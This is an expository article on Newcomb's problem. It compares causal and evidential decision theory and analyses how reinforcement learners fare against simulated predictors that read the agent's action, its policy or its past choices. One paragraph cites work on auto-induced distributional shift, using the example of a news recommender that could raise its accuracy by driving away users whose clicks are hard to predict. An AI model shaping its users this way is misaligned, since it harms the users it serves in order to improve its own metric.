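# Newcomb's problem with a predictor trained on the agent's past choices

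## Newcomb's problem and why it is posed as a single choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A person takes either one box or two, and the money in one of the boxes depends on what someone else predicted the person would do. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Philosophers have since used it to contrast two accounts of rational choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose expected outcome is best given that one has taken it.

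Programmers can also turn the problem into an environment in which a software agent learns by playing repeatedly, and the predictor can then be a statistical model of the agent's past choices. With such a predictor, a choice in one round can change what the opaque box holds in later rounds. The original puzzle rules this out by posing a single choice.

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a participant who enters a facility, where a predictor examines them and perhaps looks into their history. The participant then sees two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. They may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and they keep whatever is inside. Before the participant chooses, the predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing,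 or left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The participant believes that the predictor is probably right. M denotes the large prize and K the sure sum.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (M in the opaque box) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

People disagree about what to do, and each side tends to find its own answer obvious. A July 1973 column on the puzzle in *Scientific American* drew many letters, and Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's tally of the first 148 readers who had tried to resolve it. Eighty-nine would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the rest thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and five proposed to cheat.

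### The two calculations

Start with EDT. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. If the participant one-boxes, the opaque box is full with probability R. If the participant two-boxes, it is full only when the predictor has made a mistake, which has probability 1 − R. So the expected payoffs are:

- one-boxing: R × M
- two-boxing: (1 − R) × M + K

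At R = 0.9, Neal gets $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever R is greater than ½ + K/(2M), which with the usual sums is 0.5005. A predictor that barely beats a coin toss is therefore enough. Cutting the ratio of M to K from 1,000 to 10 only raises the bar to 0.55. (These cutoffs assume that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last.)

The low threshold surprises people. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged how people behave, and that many would still take only one. Either way, the low threshold matters to anyone who wants to build the problem, because the two theories already give different advice at accuracies that ordinary statistical methods might reach.

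A follower of CDT asks instead what each act would bring about. Let p be the participant's probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Nothing the participant does now can move money in or out, so the same p goes into both lines:

- one-boxing: p × M
- two-boxing: p × M + K

The difference is K, whatever p is. A participant who thinks the box is as likely full as empty expects $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from two. There is no need to estimate p, so defenders of two-boxing usually skip the calculation and point to the table. Their dominance argument is that two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the argument with a friend who helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "take both" whether the box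 is empty or full, so you know her advice without looking at the signal.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the contrast in symbols, with A for the act and U for the utility. EDT picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a. CDT picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if something outside the agents set their act to a. The two quantities rank the options alike in many everyday decisions, but in Newcomb's problem they differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

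### Evidence without influence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a case in which dominance reasoning goes wrong. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to hold the result fixed while comparing the two options, even though studying changes her chance of passing.

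Many of the letter writers thought that the participant in front of the boxes makes the same mistake. They held that dominance applies only where the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts, and the contents of the opaque box are not independent of the choice. Relabeling the columns of the table "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" makes them independent of the choice, but then neither choice dominates. Two-boxing pays $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong.

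Nozick had formulated this rule in his original essay and then given it up. In Gardner's column, he explains why with a story about a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a dominant gene that kills in the middle thirties and also brings a tendency towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be a sign that he has the gene, so he goes into baseball to live longer. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's career is evidence about who his father is but has no influence on it. For Nozick, it matters whether the act influences the state, not just whether it changes our estimate of it. He added that a clear parallel case does not by itself settle a hard one.

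One-boxers have a reply that parallel cases don't rebut, which is that they nearly always leave with a million, while two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer, in a comparison from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. Likewise, the one-boxers' million was already in the box before they chose. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years.

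Both sides agree on the structure that makes the puzzle hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its essential feature as "an inferior act's correlation with a good state that it does not causally promote". MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw this structure as a diagram in which arrows stand for causal influence. The participant's predisposition has one arrow to the choice and another to the prediction, and the choice and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff. No arrow runs from the choice to the prediction. EDT conditions on the choice, which is evidence about the predisposition and therefore about the prediction, so one-boxing is evidence that the opaque box is full. CDT treats the choice as an intervention from outside, which removes the arrow from the predisposition to the choice,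 so the choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains.

Followers of the two theories disagree because the choice is evidence about the prediction but has no effect on the money. If the choice were no evidence about the prediction, followers of both would take both boxes. If the choice had a large enough effect on the money, followers of both would leave the $1,000, for the same reason that the student should study.

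### The conditions that keep the puzzle intact

Setting up a situation in which a choice is evidence about the box's contents but has no effect on them takes some care. Neal, who favours two-boxing in every version that present-day methods could realise, lists thirteen conditions. Several minor ones require that the participants be human, that some take one box and some take two, and that they care only about the money. The most important ones concern timing, knowledge and motive.

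The contents of the boxes must be final before deliberation starts. The predictor makes its forecast and fills the boxes, and the participant then goes into a room with pencil, paper and ample time to think. Neal considers the time for thought crucial, because any deliberation before the boxes were full might influence the prediction, and CDT would then no longer clearly favour two boxes. Some of Gardner's readers had noticed this and said that if the predictor was still watching when they began to consider the problem, they would do their best to settle on one box so that the predictor could detect their choice. If the prediction came earlier, they would take both. Neal also dismisses a proposal to build the predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision about 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Such a predictor might be accurate, but it would leave less than half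 a second to think.

The next condition is that, given the act, the participant's own probability that the prediction is correct must stay at R, whatever else they know about themselves or the predictor's method. Otherwise, the participant isn't justified in using R in the EDT calculation. Neal shows how easily this condition fails with a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, and on either theory she should then take both.

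Random choice causes similar trouble. Suppose half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly. It forecasts each group's more likely choice and is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the box is full, whichever choice the random draw produces. R is therefore useless to that participant, even though the predictor's public record is accurate.

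Repetition threatens the condition on motive, which requires that only the money from the present play matter to the participant. They must have no reason to try to change what the predictor will expect of them later, or what another participant will receive. Neal remarks that this probably means nobody can take part more than once. (He calls a single play an "episode", but this report uses "round" because "episode" has a different sense in machine learning.) The philosopher J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 and thought it foreign to the spirit of the problem.

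If a participant will play again next week and the predictor keeps records, leaving the $1,000 on the table today may cause the box to be full next time. This is an ordinary causal effect, but the CDT calculation above omits it because it counts only today's payoff. Neal is right to say "probably", however, because a second round would do no harm if the participant knew that the predictor could learn nothing about the first.

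### Policy, reward, episode and discount factor

Software agents usually face the problem through reinforcement learning, a class of methods by which a program learns to act from numerical feedback. An everyday example can introduce the vocabulary. A guest rents a holiday flat for a week and decides every evening whether to wash the dishes.

The guest's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which they pick an action, such as "always wash" or "wash with probability 0.7". The reward is the number they receive after each action. Suppose washing up loses the guest 2 points in the evening, and a clean kitchen earns them 5 points the next morning. An episode is the period over which a learning algorithm adds up rewards to judge an action. Here it is the week's stay, after which a cleaner resets the flat for somebody else. On the last evening, washing up gains the guest nothing, because they would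 get the clean kitchen only after the episode ends.

The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each round it lies in the future. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the quantity that the agent tries to make large, the return, as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, washing up on an ordinary evening is worth −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 points, so the guest should wash. The balance tips at γ = 0.4, and below that the dishes stay in the sink. At γ = 0 only the reward of the current round counts, and an algorithm that learns in this way is a myopic learner. Values close to 1 discount gently: in Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps still counts for 0.86. Murphy also reads γ as a statement about how long things will last, with a chance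 of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. On that reading γ = 0.95 suits an agent that expects about 20 more steps.

In these terms, the action is taking one box or two, the reward is the money, and the policy is the agent's probability of one-boxing. The classic puzzle is a single one-round episode.

In a single round, a learning algorithm finds out only what one action paid, so it needs many rounds to tell which action pays better. If the predictor in those rounds uses the agent's earlier choices, as some simulated predictors do, then taking one box now can lead the predictor to fill the box in later rounds. An agent that counts later rewards therefore has the motive that Neal's condition excludes.

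## Three ways to simulate the predictor

A program that simulates the predictor for a software agent has less to go on than a predictor that examines people. The programmer has to generate the forecast from one of three sources: the action the agent has just taken, the policy from which it draws its actions, or the record of its actions in earlier rounds. The source determines what the agent can influence through its choices.

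All three designs are called Newcomb's problem, and the predictor's accuracy does not show which one a programmer has used. Telling them apart requires checking the order of events within a round, especially whether the agent has already acted when the program makes its forecast.

### Forecasts generated from the action

In the shortest program, the agent first takes one box or two. The program reads that action, then predicts it correctly with probability R and predicts the opposite otherwise. It fills the opaque box or leaves it empty based on the prediction, and pays out. This is an action-reading predictor. It needs no model of the agent, and the programmer sets its accuracy directly by choosing R.

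Researchers at the Technical University of Munich used this design in 2016, in a study of decision dilemmas for robots and operator-controlled vehicles. Their learner used SARSA, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate Q of the return from each action. After every round it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards what it observed:

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α [r + γ Q(a′)]

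Here r is the reward, a′ is the next action, and α is a small step size. The Munich group ran the learner 50 times for 10,000 steps. It learned to take both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 0.75, and one box when it was higher.

An action-reading predictor starts afresh every round, so the term γQ(a′) adds the same amount, on average, to both estimates, which then differ only by the difference in immediate reward. The average rewards are the two expected payoffs in the EDT calculation, so the learner should switch at the same cutoff, ½ + K/(2M), or 0.75 if M is twice K.

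A follower of CDT who had read the code would behave in the same way as the learner, so the learner's behavior doesn't show that it has discovered EDT. If someone outside the program forces the action, the opaque box is full with probability R for one-boxing and 1 − R for two-boxing. The action therefore causes the contents of the box, and hence the reward. Taking both boxes no longer dominates, and CDT and EDT give the same advice at every accuracy.

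Moving the coin toss to an earlier line does not help. The program could decide before the round begins whether the forecast will be correct, but it would still need the agent's action to determine which forecast is correct. Telling the agent that the box was full or empty all along makes no difference either.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, point out that one can model this version as a regular Markov decision process, the standard kind of environment in reinforcement learning, where the reward and the next state depend only on the present state and the action. Ordinary algorithms have guarantees in such environments, and the Munich learner behaved as those guarantees would suggest. The experiment is a sound check on the algorithm, but it can't show how a learner handles a choice that is evidence about the box without affecting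 it.

A dispute about the human version of the problem involves the same distinction. Wolpert and Benford argued in 2011 that Newcomb's problem is incompletely specified, because readers can take the forecast to be either tied to the actual choice or probabilistically independent of it. Neal objects that the second reading removes the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. An action-reading predictor has that skill only because the action causes the forecast. For the choice to be evidence about the forecast without causing it, the programmer needs to base the forecast on something that exists before the action and also shapes it, most obviously the agent's policy.

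### Forecasts generated from the policy

A policy-reading predictor looks up x, the agent's current probability of one-boxing. It then predicts one-boxing with probability x and fills the box accordingly. The agent acts afterward, using the same x but a separate random draw. If the predictor cannot read x directly, it can estimate x by running copies of the agent many times and counting how often they one-box. Bell and colleagues note that this is always possible for an environment that has the agent's source code. They regard the policy-reading predictor as the more realistic version for AI, since a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone who has its code can find the probabilities behind its actions.

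The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose that every day the car picks at random between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which style it has picked, so they treat it the same way every day, and the car does better on careful days. Then suppose a company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Drivers learn that these cars give way, and start cutting in. These cars do worse than the first car did on its careful days, because other drivers are now responding to the policy.

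Bell and colleagues call such environments Newcomblike decision processes. They differ from Markov decision processes in that rewards and transitions may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. Their version of Newcomb's problem has M = 10 and K = 5. At a given x, one-boxing pays 10x on average and two-boxing pays 10x + 5. The policy as a whole earns

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x.

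| Probability of one-boxing (x) | Average reward when the agent one-boxes | Average reward when the agent two-boxes | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, yet the last column is highest at the top, where the agent always one-boxes. (The entry for two-boxing at x = 1 is what the agent would get if it departed from its policy once.)

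Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and favour the one with the higher estimate. SARSA and Q-learning are examples. A learner that starts at x = 0.9 finds that taking one box earns about 9 and taking two earns about 14, so it shifts towards two boxes. The program reads the new policy and fills the box less often. Both estimates fall, but the gap of 5 stays, so the learner keeps shifting. It can end up earning 5 a round, where a constant one-boxer would earn 10.

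### Ratifiability

Bell and colleagues use the term "ratifiable", from philosophical decision theory, to describe the policies to which this kind of learner can converge. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that has adopted it, and knows that the environment has responded to it, would have no reason to prefer any other action to the ones the policy picks.

Always two-boxing passes this test. The predictor predicts it, so the opaque box is empty, and switching to one box would reduce the payoff from 5 to 0. Always one-boxing fails, because the opaque box is full and taking both would yield 15. A mixed policy would pass only if both actions had the same payoff, which they never do. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable policy, although it earns the least.

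Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. They assume that the learner ends up almost always choosing the action with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to. Suppose the policy converged to one-boxing. The estimates would approach the true values for that policy, which are 10 for one box and 15 for two. The learner would then take two boxes, so its policy cannot converge to one-boxing.

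Accurate estimates require the learner to keep exploring, which means still trying the action it currently thinks is worse. If it stops, it only has to meet a weaker condition, that the actions it still takes pay equally well. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including constant one-boxing. A learner could settle on one-boxing by luck if its first few one-boxing rounds paid 10, its two-boxing rounds paid 5, and it never tried two boxes again. It would then have no way to correct its estimate for two-boxing, but it would earn twice as much as a learner that kept exploring.

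A learner can mostly one-box without contradicting the theorem if its policy never settles. Take a learner that estimates each action's value by averaging all its past rewards, nearly always picks the action with the higher estimate, and occasionally tries the other at random. Suppose it is mostly one-boxing, with its estimate for one box near 10 and its estimate for two boxes just below. A random try of two boxes pays 15, because the predictor expected one-boxing, and this lifts the second estimate above the first. The learner switches to two-boxing, but the predictor reads the new policy and leaves the box empty. The next payoff is 5, the estimate drops back, and the learner returns to one box. As random tries become rarer, so does two-boxing, and the learner takes one box in almost all rounds, though its policy never converges. The conditions that Bell and colleagues derive for long-run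 frequencies allow this. They rule out a lasting split between the two actions, because actions that keep a positive share of the rounds must pay equally when the agent always takes them, and here one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 5.

Ratifiable policies are sometimes good. In Death in Damascus, another standard puzzle, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts you will be in. Choosing evenly at random is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. But the learner with rare random tries cannot settle on it, because it always gives one city a much higher probability than the other. So the theorem identifies the policies a learner may settle on, but does not guarantee that the learner will settle on one.

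Environments that respond to an agent's dispositions cause trouble for other algorithms too. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues) studies programs that simulate the agent and base rewards on what it would do in situations it may not be in. In one example, a button appears on a quarter of turns, and the agent gains 1 point for pressing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the program simulates the agent to determine whether it would have pressed a button, and the real agent loses 1 point if so and gains 1 if not. Once the button appears, pressing it earns more on that turn, just as taking the thousand dollars does in Newcomb's problem. But an agent that always presses averages −0.5 points a turn, while one that never presses averages +0.5.

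Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. Q-learning averaged −0.45 and its neural-network version, DQN, averaged −0.47. A2C and PPO, which adjust action probabilities directly, averaged −0.50 and −0.24. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each button would have averaged zero. The result applies to Newcomb's problem only by analogy, but it suggests that the weakness Bell and colleagues found is not limited to learners that keep a table of values.

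### Agents that choose a whole policy

The payoff table above suggests a remedy, which is to compare policies instead of actions. A learner that tried "always take one box" for a while, then "always take both", and kept a score for each would score the first at 10 and the second at 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners of this type, which come to prefer the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider.

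*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate agent. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose environment is too complicated for them to model exactly. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent may instead hold a set of probability distributions without weighting them. It rates each policy by its lowest expected reward across the set and picks the policy with the highest rating.

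Aryal and colleagues put 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. Their predictor reads the policy but makes mistakes, so that with accuracy R it forecasts one-boxing with probability

x × (2R − 1) + (1 − R).

At R = 1 this probability is x, and at R = ½ it is ½ whatever the agent's policy. The expected reward is ten times this probability, plus 1 − x for the rounds in which the agent also takes the transparent box. Raising x from 0 to 1 changes the reward by 10 × (2R − 1) − 1, which is zero at R = 0.55. The best policy is to always one-box above that accuracy and always two-box below it. At exactly 0.55 every policy earns 5.5. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent consistently chose the best policy.

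Aryal and colleagues present this as a success where classical decision theories fail. But the agent succeeds by planning, since it starts with the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and as they write, "there is nothing to be learned". The worst-case rule also contributes little. When an agent knows its environment exactly, the set contains only one distribution, so the worst case is the ordinary expected value. Any planner that ranked whole policies by the same formula would have made the same choices.

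It is also doubtful that CDT loses here. In each round the agent selects a policy, then passes it to the environment with an action. If selecting the policy counts as the choice, that choice causes the forecast, so CDT recommends one-boxing above 0.55. If drawing the action counts as the choice, the forecast does not depend on it, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal's timing condition rules out the first reading, because the agent can still influence the predictor under that reading.

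### Forecasts generated from the record

A history-fitted predictor uses the agent's past choices, not its current action or policy. Before the agent acts, the program computes a forecast from the stored choices and fills the box accordingly. The agent then acts, and the program adds the new choice to the record. The simplest example is the copy predictor, which forecasts that the agent will repeat its last choice.

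Within the round, the agent is in the same position as Neal's participant. The money is already in place, and the agent gains K by taking both boxes. The choice can affect only the program's forecasts in later rounds.

### Does every reinforcement learner come to one-box?

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, seems to contradict Bell and colleagues. Commenting on Finnveden (2019), *Formalising decision theory is hard*, she wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing in the iterated problem, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money", though she has since narrowed this to nearly any reasonable algorithm. She grants that such algorithms look like CDT on the surface. But an agent has to learn its model of the world from experience, and the causal links in a learned model need not be physical. In this problem, the agent comes to believe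 that taking one box makes the money appear.

Whether this is right depends on the predictor. A value-based learner that currently one-boxes with probability 0.9, with M = 10 and K = 5 as before, can move in either direction. If the predictor matches every action without error, one box always pays 10 and two boxes always pay 5, so the learner moves towards one-boxing. If the predictor instead draws its forecast from the policy, one box pays 9 on average and two boxes pay 14, so the learner moves towards two-boxing. The reversal comes from the one round in ten in which the agent takes both boxes. In those rounds, the opaque box is always empty with the action-matching predictor but full nine times out of ten with the policy-reading one.

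Kosoy's argument needs the predictor that matches every action. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), she explained how an infra-Bayesian agent would handle the iterated problem. The agent entertains the hypothesis that the predictor may forecast anything, but that a false forecast will bring infinite utility. Since the agent plans for the worst case, and infinite utility is never the worst case, it acts as if all forecasts will be true, and so it takes one box. Kosoy defends this hypothesis by arguing that experience never contradicts it, because by assumption the predictor is good and the agent never sees a forecast fail. In the environment of Bell and colleagues, an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.9 would often see forecasts fail, because the forecast and the action are separate draws and disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of rounds.

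If the agent never randomises, the two predictors behave identically. A forecast drawn from a policy that always takes one box is always right. But an agent with that policy never learns what taking two boxes would have paid, like the learner that stopped exploring.

Kosoy made much the same distinction when Abram Demski asked her, in the discussion under Finnveden's post, about a predictor much slower than the agent. She answered that the agent will converge to one-boxing if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, and to two-boxing if the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores the choices. The two-boxing case fits the theorem about ratifiable policies. The broad claim is therefore false as she first worded it, though her reply to Demski includes the exception.

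She also gives a different reason from her original one for one-boxing against a predictor that learns. She says the agent would know that one-boxing for long enough will cause the predictor to fill the box. This is ordinary physical causation, in which earlier choices affect later rounds.

| Kind of predictor | What the program reads | When it makes the forecast | What the learner's choice can affect |
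|---|---|---|---|
| Action-reading | The action just taken | After the agent acts | The action affects the forecast and the reward in the same round |
| Policy-reading | The agent's current action probabilities | Before the agent acts, once its policy for the round is in place | The policy affects the forecast in the same round, but the action drawn from it does not |
| History-fitted | The record of past choices | Before the agent acts | The action affects forecasts in later rounds |

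## How today's choice fills tomorrow's box

Imagine a software agent that plays one round a day against a history-fitted predictor. On Monday it takes only the opaque box. That choice affects Tuesday's payoff through a series of ordinary operations in the program:

1. The program adds Monday's choice to the record.
2. It refits the predictor to the longer record.
3. It computes Tuesday's forecast, which is now more likely to be one-boxing than if the agent had taken both boxes on Monday.
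4. It puts M in Tuesday's opaque box if the forecast is one-boxing, and otherwise leaves the box empty.
5. The agent collects whatever Tuesday's box holds.

Monday's choice affects Tuesday's box only if the program saves that choice and refits the predictor with it before filling the box. Even then, the effect can be small, because one more choice may hardly change a predictor fitted to a thousand old ones. The copy predictor uses only the last choice, so Monday's choice alone determines its prediction for Tuesday.

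### The diagram over three rounds

The diagram that MacDermott and colleagues draw for the single-choice problem covers only one round. A history-fitted predictor requires a longer one. Over three rounds it has these arrows:

| Where | Arrows | Does the single-choice problem have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | forecast 1 → box 1 → reward 1; choice 1 → reward 1 | Yes |
| Between rounds 1 and 2 | choice 1 → record → refitted predictor → forecast 2 | No |
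| Round 2 | forecast 2 → box 2 → reward 2; choice 2 → reward 2 | Yes, the same arrows as in round 1 |
| Between rounds 2 and 3 | choices 1 and 2 → record → refitted predictor → forecast 3 | No |
| Round 3 | forecast 3 → box 3 → reward 3; choice 3 → reward 3 | Yes, the same arrows as in round 1 |

The agent's policy also has an arrow to each of the three choices. It has no arrow of its own to the forecasts, because the program computes them from the record alone. The policy can influence Tuesday's forecast only by way of what the agent did on Monday. (If the agent is learning, each reward also influences its later policy. The calculations below take the policy as given.)

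In every round, the prediction comes before the choice, so the causal diagram has no arrow from the choice to that round's prediction. Sjölander omits this arrow for the same reason, but models only one decision and leaves repeated decisions to future work.

A round's choice and forecast can still be correlated. An agent that usually one-boxes probably did so on Monday and will probably do so on Tuesday. Tuesday's choice is therefore evidence about Tuesday's forecast for an observer who has not seen the record, though the choice has no effect on the forecast. But an agent that remembers the record and knows how the predictor works can compute the forecast itself. Against the copy predictor, it only has to remember yesterday's choice to know what is in the opaque box before choosing.

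### What one choice is worth against the copy predictor

Against the copy predictor, today's opaque box is full exactly when the agent took one box yesterday. The reward in round t is

rₜ = M × [one-boxing in round t − 1] + K × [two-boxing in round t],

where each square bracket equals 1 if the agent made that choice in that round and 0 if it did not.

Today's choice enters the formula for two rounds. Two-boxing adds K to today's reward. One-boxing adds M to tomorrow's reward, which is worth γM today. By the day after tomorrow the choice no longer matters, because the predictor will be copying a newer one. Today's choice therefore contributes K to the return if the agent takes both boxes and γM if it takes one. The net gain from one-boxing is

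γM − K.

CDT recommends one-boxing when this is positive, that is, when γ exceeds K/M. The threshold doesn't depend on whether today's box is full or on the agent's earlier or later choices, because the contributions of different choices add up. It applies only if another round follows. In a round the agent knows is the last, one-boxing costs K and gains nothing.

With the standard sums, the threshold is 0.001. If γ is interpreted as the chance that the game continues, CDT recommends leaving the $1,000 whenever that chance exceeds one in a thousand. In terms of interest, giving up $1,000 today for $1,000,000 in the next round is worthwhile at any rate below 99,900% per round. Aryal and colleagues used payoffs of 10 and 1 with their policy-reading predictor. Against the copy predictor, those payoffs would give a threshold of 0.1, still far below the values of 0.95 or 0.99 common in reinforcement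 learning.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built effectively the same environment without mentioning Newcomb's problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. A news recommender, for example, could raise its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They wanted a very simple environment in which an agent could gain by causing such a shift.

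They based it on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, the agent plays against its own previous move. It receives 0 for cooperating after it cooperated, ½ for defecting after it cooperated, −1 for cooperating after it defected, and −½ for defecting after it defected. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change how policies compare, and gives 1, 1½, 0 and ½. These are the copy predictor's payoffs with M = 1 and K = ½, where cooperating corresponds to one-boxing. The threshold for γ is then 0.5, much higher than with the usual sums, because the prize is only twice the sure amount.

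### Five rounds

The next table uses the standard amounts and shows three agents that each find a full box in round 1. The alternator takes both boxes in round 1, one box in round 2, and so on.

| Round | Constant one-boxer | Constant two-boxer | Alternator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 3 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 4 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
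| 5 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Total | $5,000,000 | $1,005,000 | $3,003,000 |
| Box in round 6 | Full | Empty | Empty |

The constant two-boxer earns $1,000 more than the constant one-boxer in round 1 and $999,000 less in every later round. The alternator takes both boxes when the opaque one is full, then takes only the opaque box when it is empty, so that it will be full in the next round. This earns the alternator $1,001,000 every two rounds, while the constant one-boxer earns $2,000,000.

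With discounting, alternating still never beats the better of the two constant strategies. One-boxing costs K and gains γM whether the box is empty or full, so it is equally worthwhile in both cases. Over an indefinite run, constant one-boxing is best when γ is above K/M, and constant two-boxing is best when γ is below it. At exactly K/M, all three agents do equally well. With γ = 0.9 and no fixed end, the discounted totals are $10,000,000 for the constant one-boxer, about $5,270,000 for the alternator and $1,010,000 for the constant two-boxer.

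The copy predictor also has no fixed accuracy R. Over the five rounds it is right every time about the constant one-boxer, four times about the constant two-boxer, and never about the alternator. In the single-choice problem the participant has to take R as given. Here the agent controls the predictor's accuracy through its own choices, but the alternator, which makes every prediction wrong, earns almost $2 million less than the constant one-boxer.

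### Dominance within a round and across rounds

The dominance argument for two-boxing still holds inside each round, where taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more today. But today's money is now only part of what the choice affects. With γ = 0.9, a full box tomorrow is worth $900,000 today, and adding it to the payoff table gives:

| | Today's box is full | Today's box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 + $900,000 = $1,900,000 | $0 + $900,000 = $900,000 |
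| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 + $0 = $1,001,000 | $1,000 + $0 = $1,000 |

The table leaves out the contribution of the agent's later choices, which is the same in all four cells. One-boxing is now better by $899,000 in both columns. A follower of CDT can accept this as a dominance argument, because today's choice doesn't affect whether today's box is full. So, measured by the whole return, one-boxing dominates two-boxing whenever γ is above the threshold.

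The old argument doesn't extend to the whole game, because the agent's choices determine whether four of the five boxes are filled. Someone could still argue that all five boxes will hold whatever they hold, so taking the extra $1,000 every time adds $5,000. This treats those four boxes as fixed, which is the same mistake made by the student who decides not to study. An agent who always two-boxes ends up $3,995,000 behind one who always one-boxes.

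### Forcing a single choice

Interventions, in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, provide a way to check which of these connections are causal. Sjölander gives the recipe. Write an equation for each variable, with its causes on the right-hand side. To intervene on a variable, delete its equation and put a fixed value in its place wherever it appears in the others. Its effects may then change, but its causes stay as they were. For the copy predictor the equations are:

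- choiceₜ := the action that the policy picks in round t
- forecastₜ := choiceₜ₋₁
- boxₜ := M if forecastₜ is one-boxing, otherwise 0
- rewardₜ := boxₜ, plus K if choiceₜ is two-boxing

If the constant two-boxer from the table is forced to take one box in round 3 only, its reward in that round falls from $1,000 to $0. Forecast 3 depends on choice 2, so it is still two-boxing and box 3 is empty. Forecast 4 depends on choice 3, so it switches to one-boxing, and the reward in round 4 rises from $1,000 to $1,001,000. Forecast 5 depends on choice 4, which was the agent's own, so it returns to two-boxing and the reward returns to $1,000. The five-round total rises from $1,005,000 to $2,004,000.

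The intervention cuts the arrow from the policy to the choice, so the gain cannot come from anything the choice reveals about the agent. The agent has a two-boxer's policy throughout, yet its box is full the next day. CDT arrives at two-boxing in the single-choice problem by cutting the same arrow and counting the effects that remain, but in the repeated problem those effects include next round's million.

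A programmer could run this test on any simulated predictor by starting two copies of the environment from the same record, forcing the agent to one-box in one copy and two-box in the other, and comparing the forecasts. MacDermott and colleagues also require the assignment to come from outside the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen it. If the agent's policy stays the same, forecasts that tend to differ today indicate that the predictor reads the agent's action, and forecasts that start to differ only tomorrow indicate that it is fitted to the agent's past choices.

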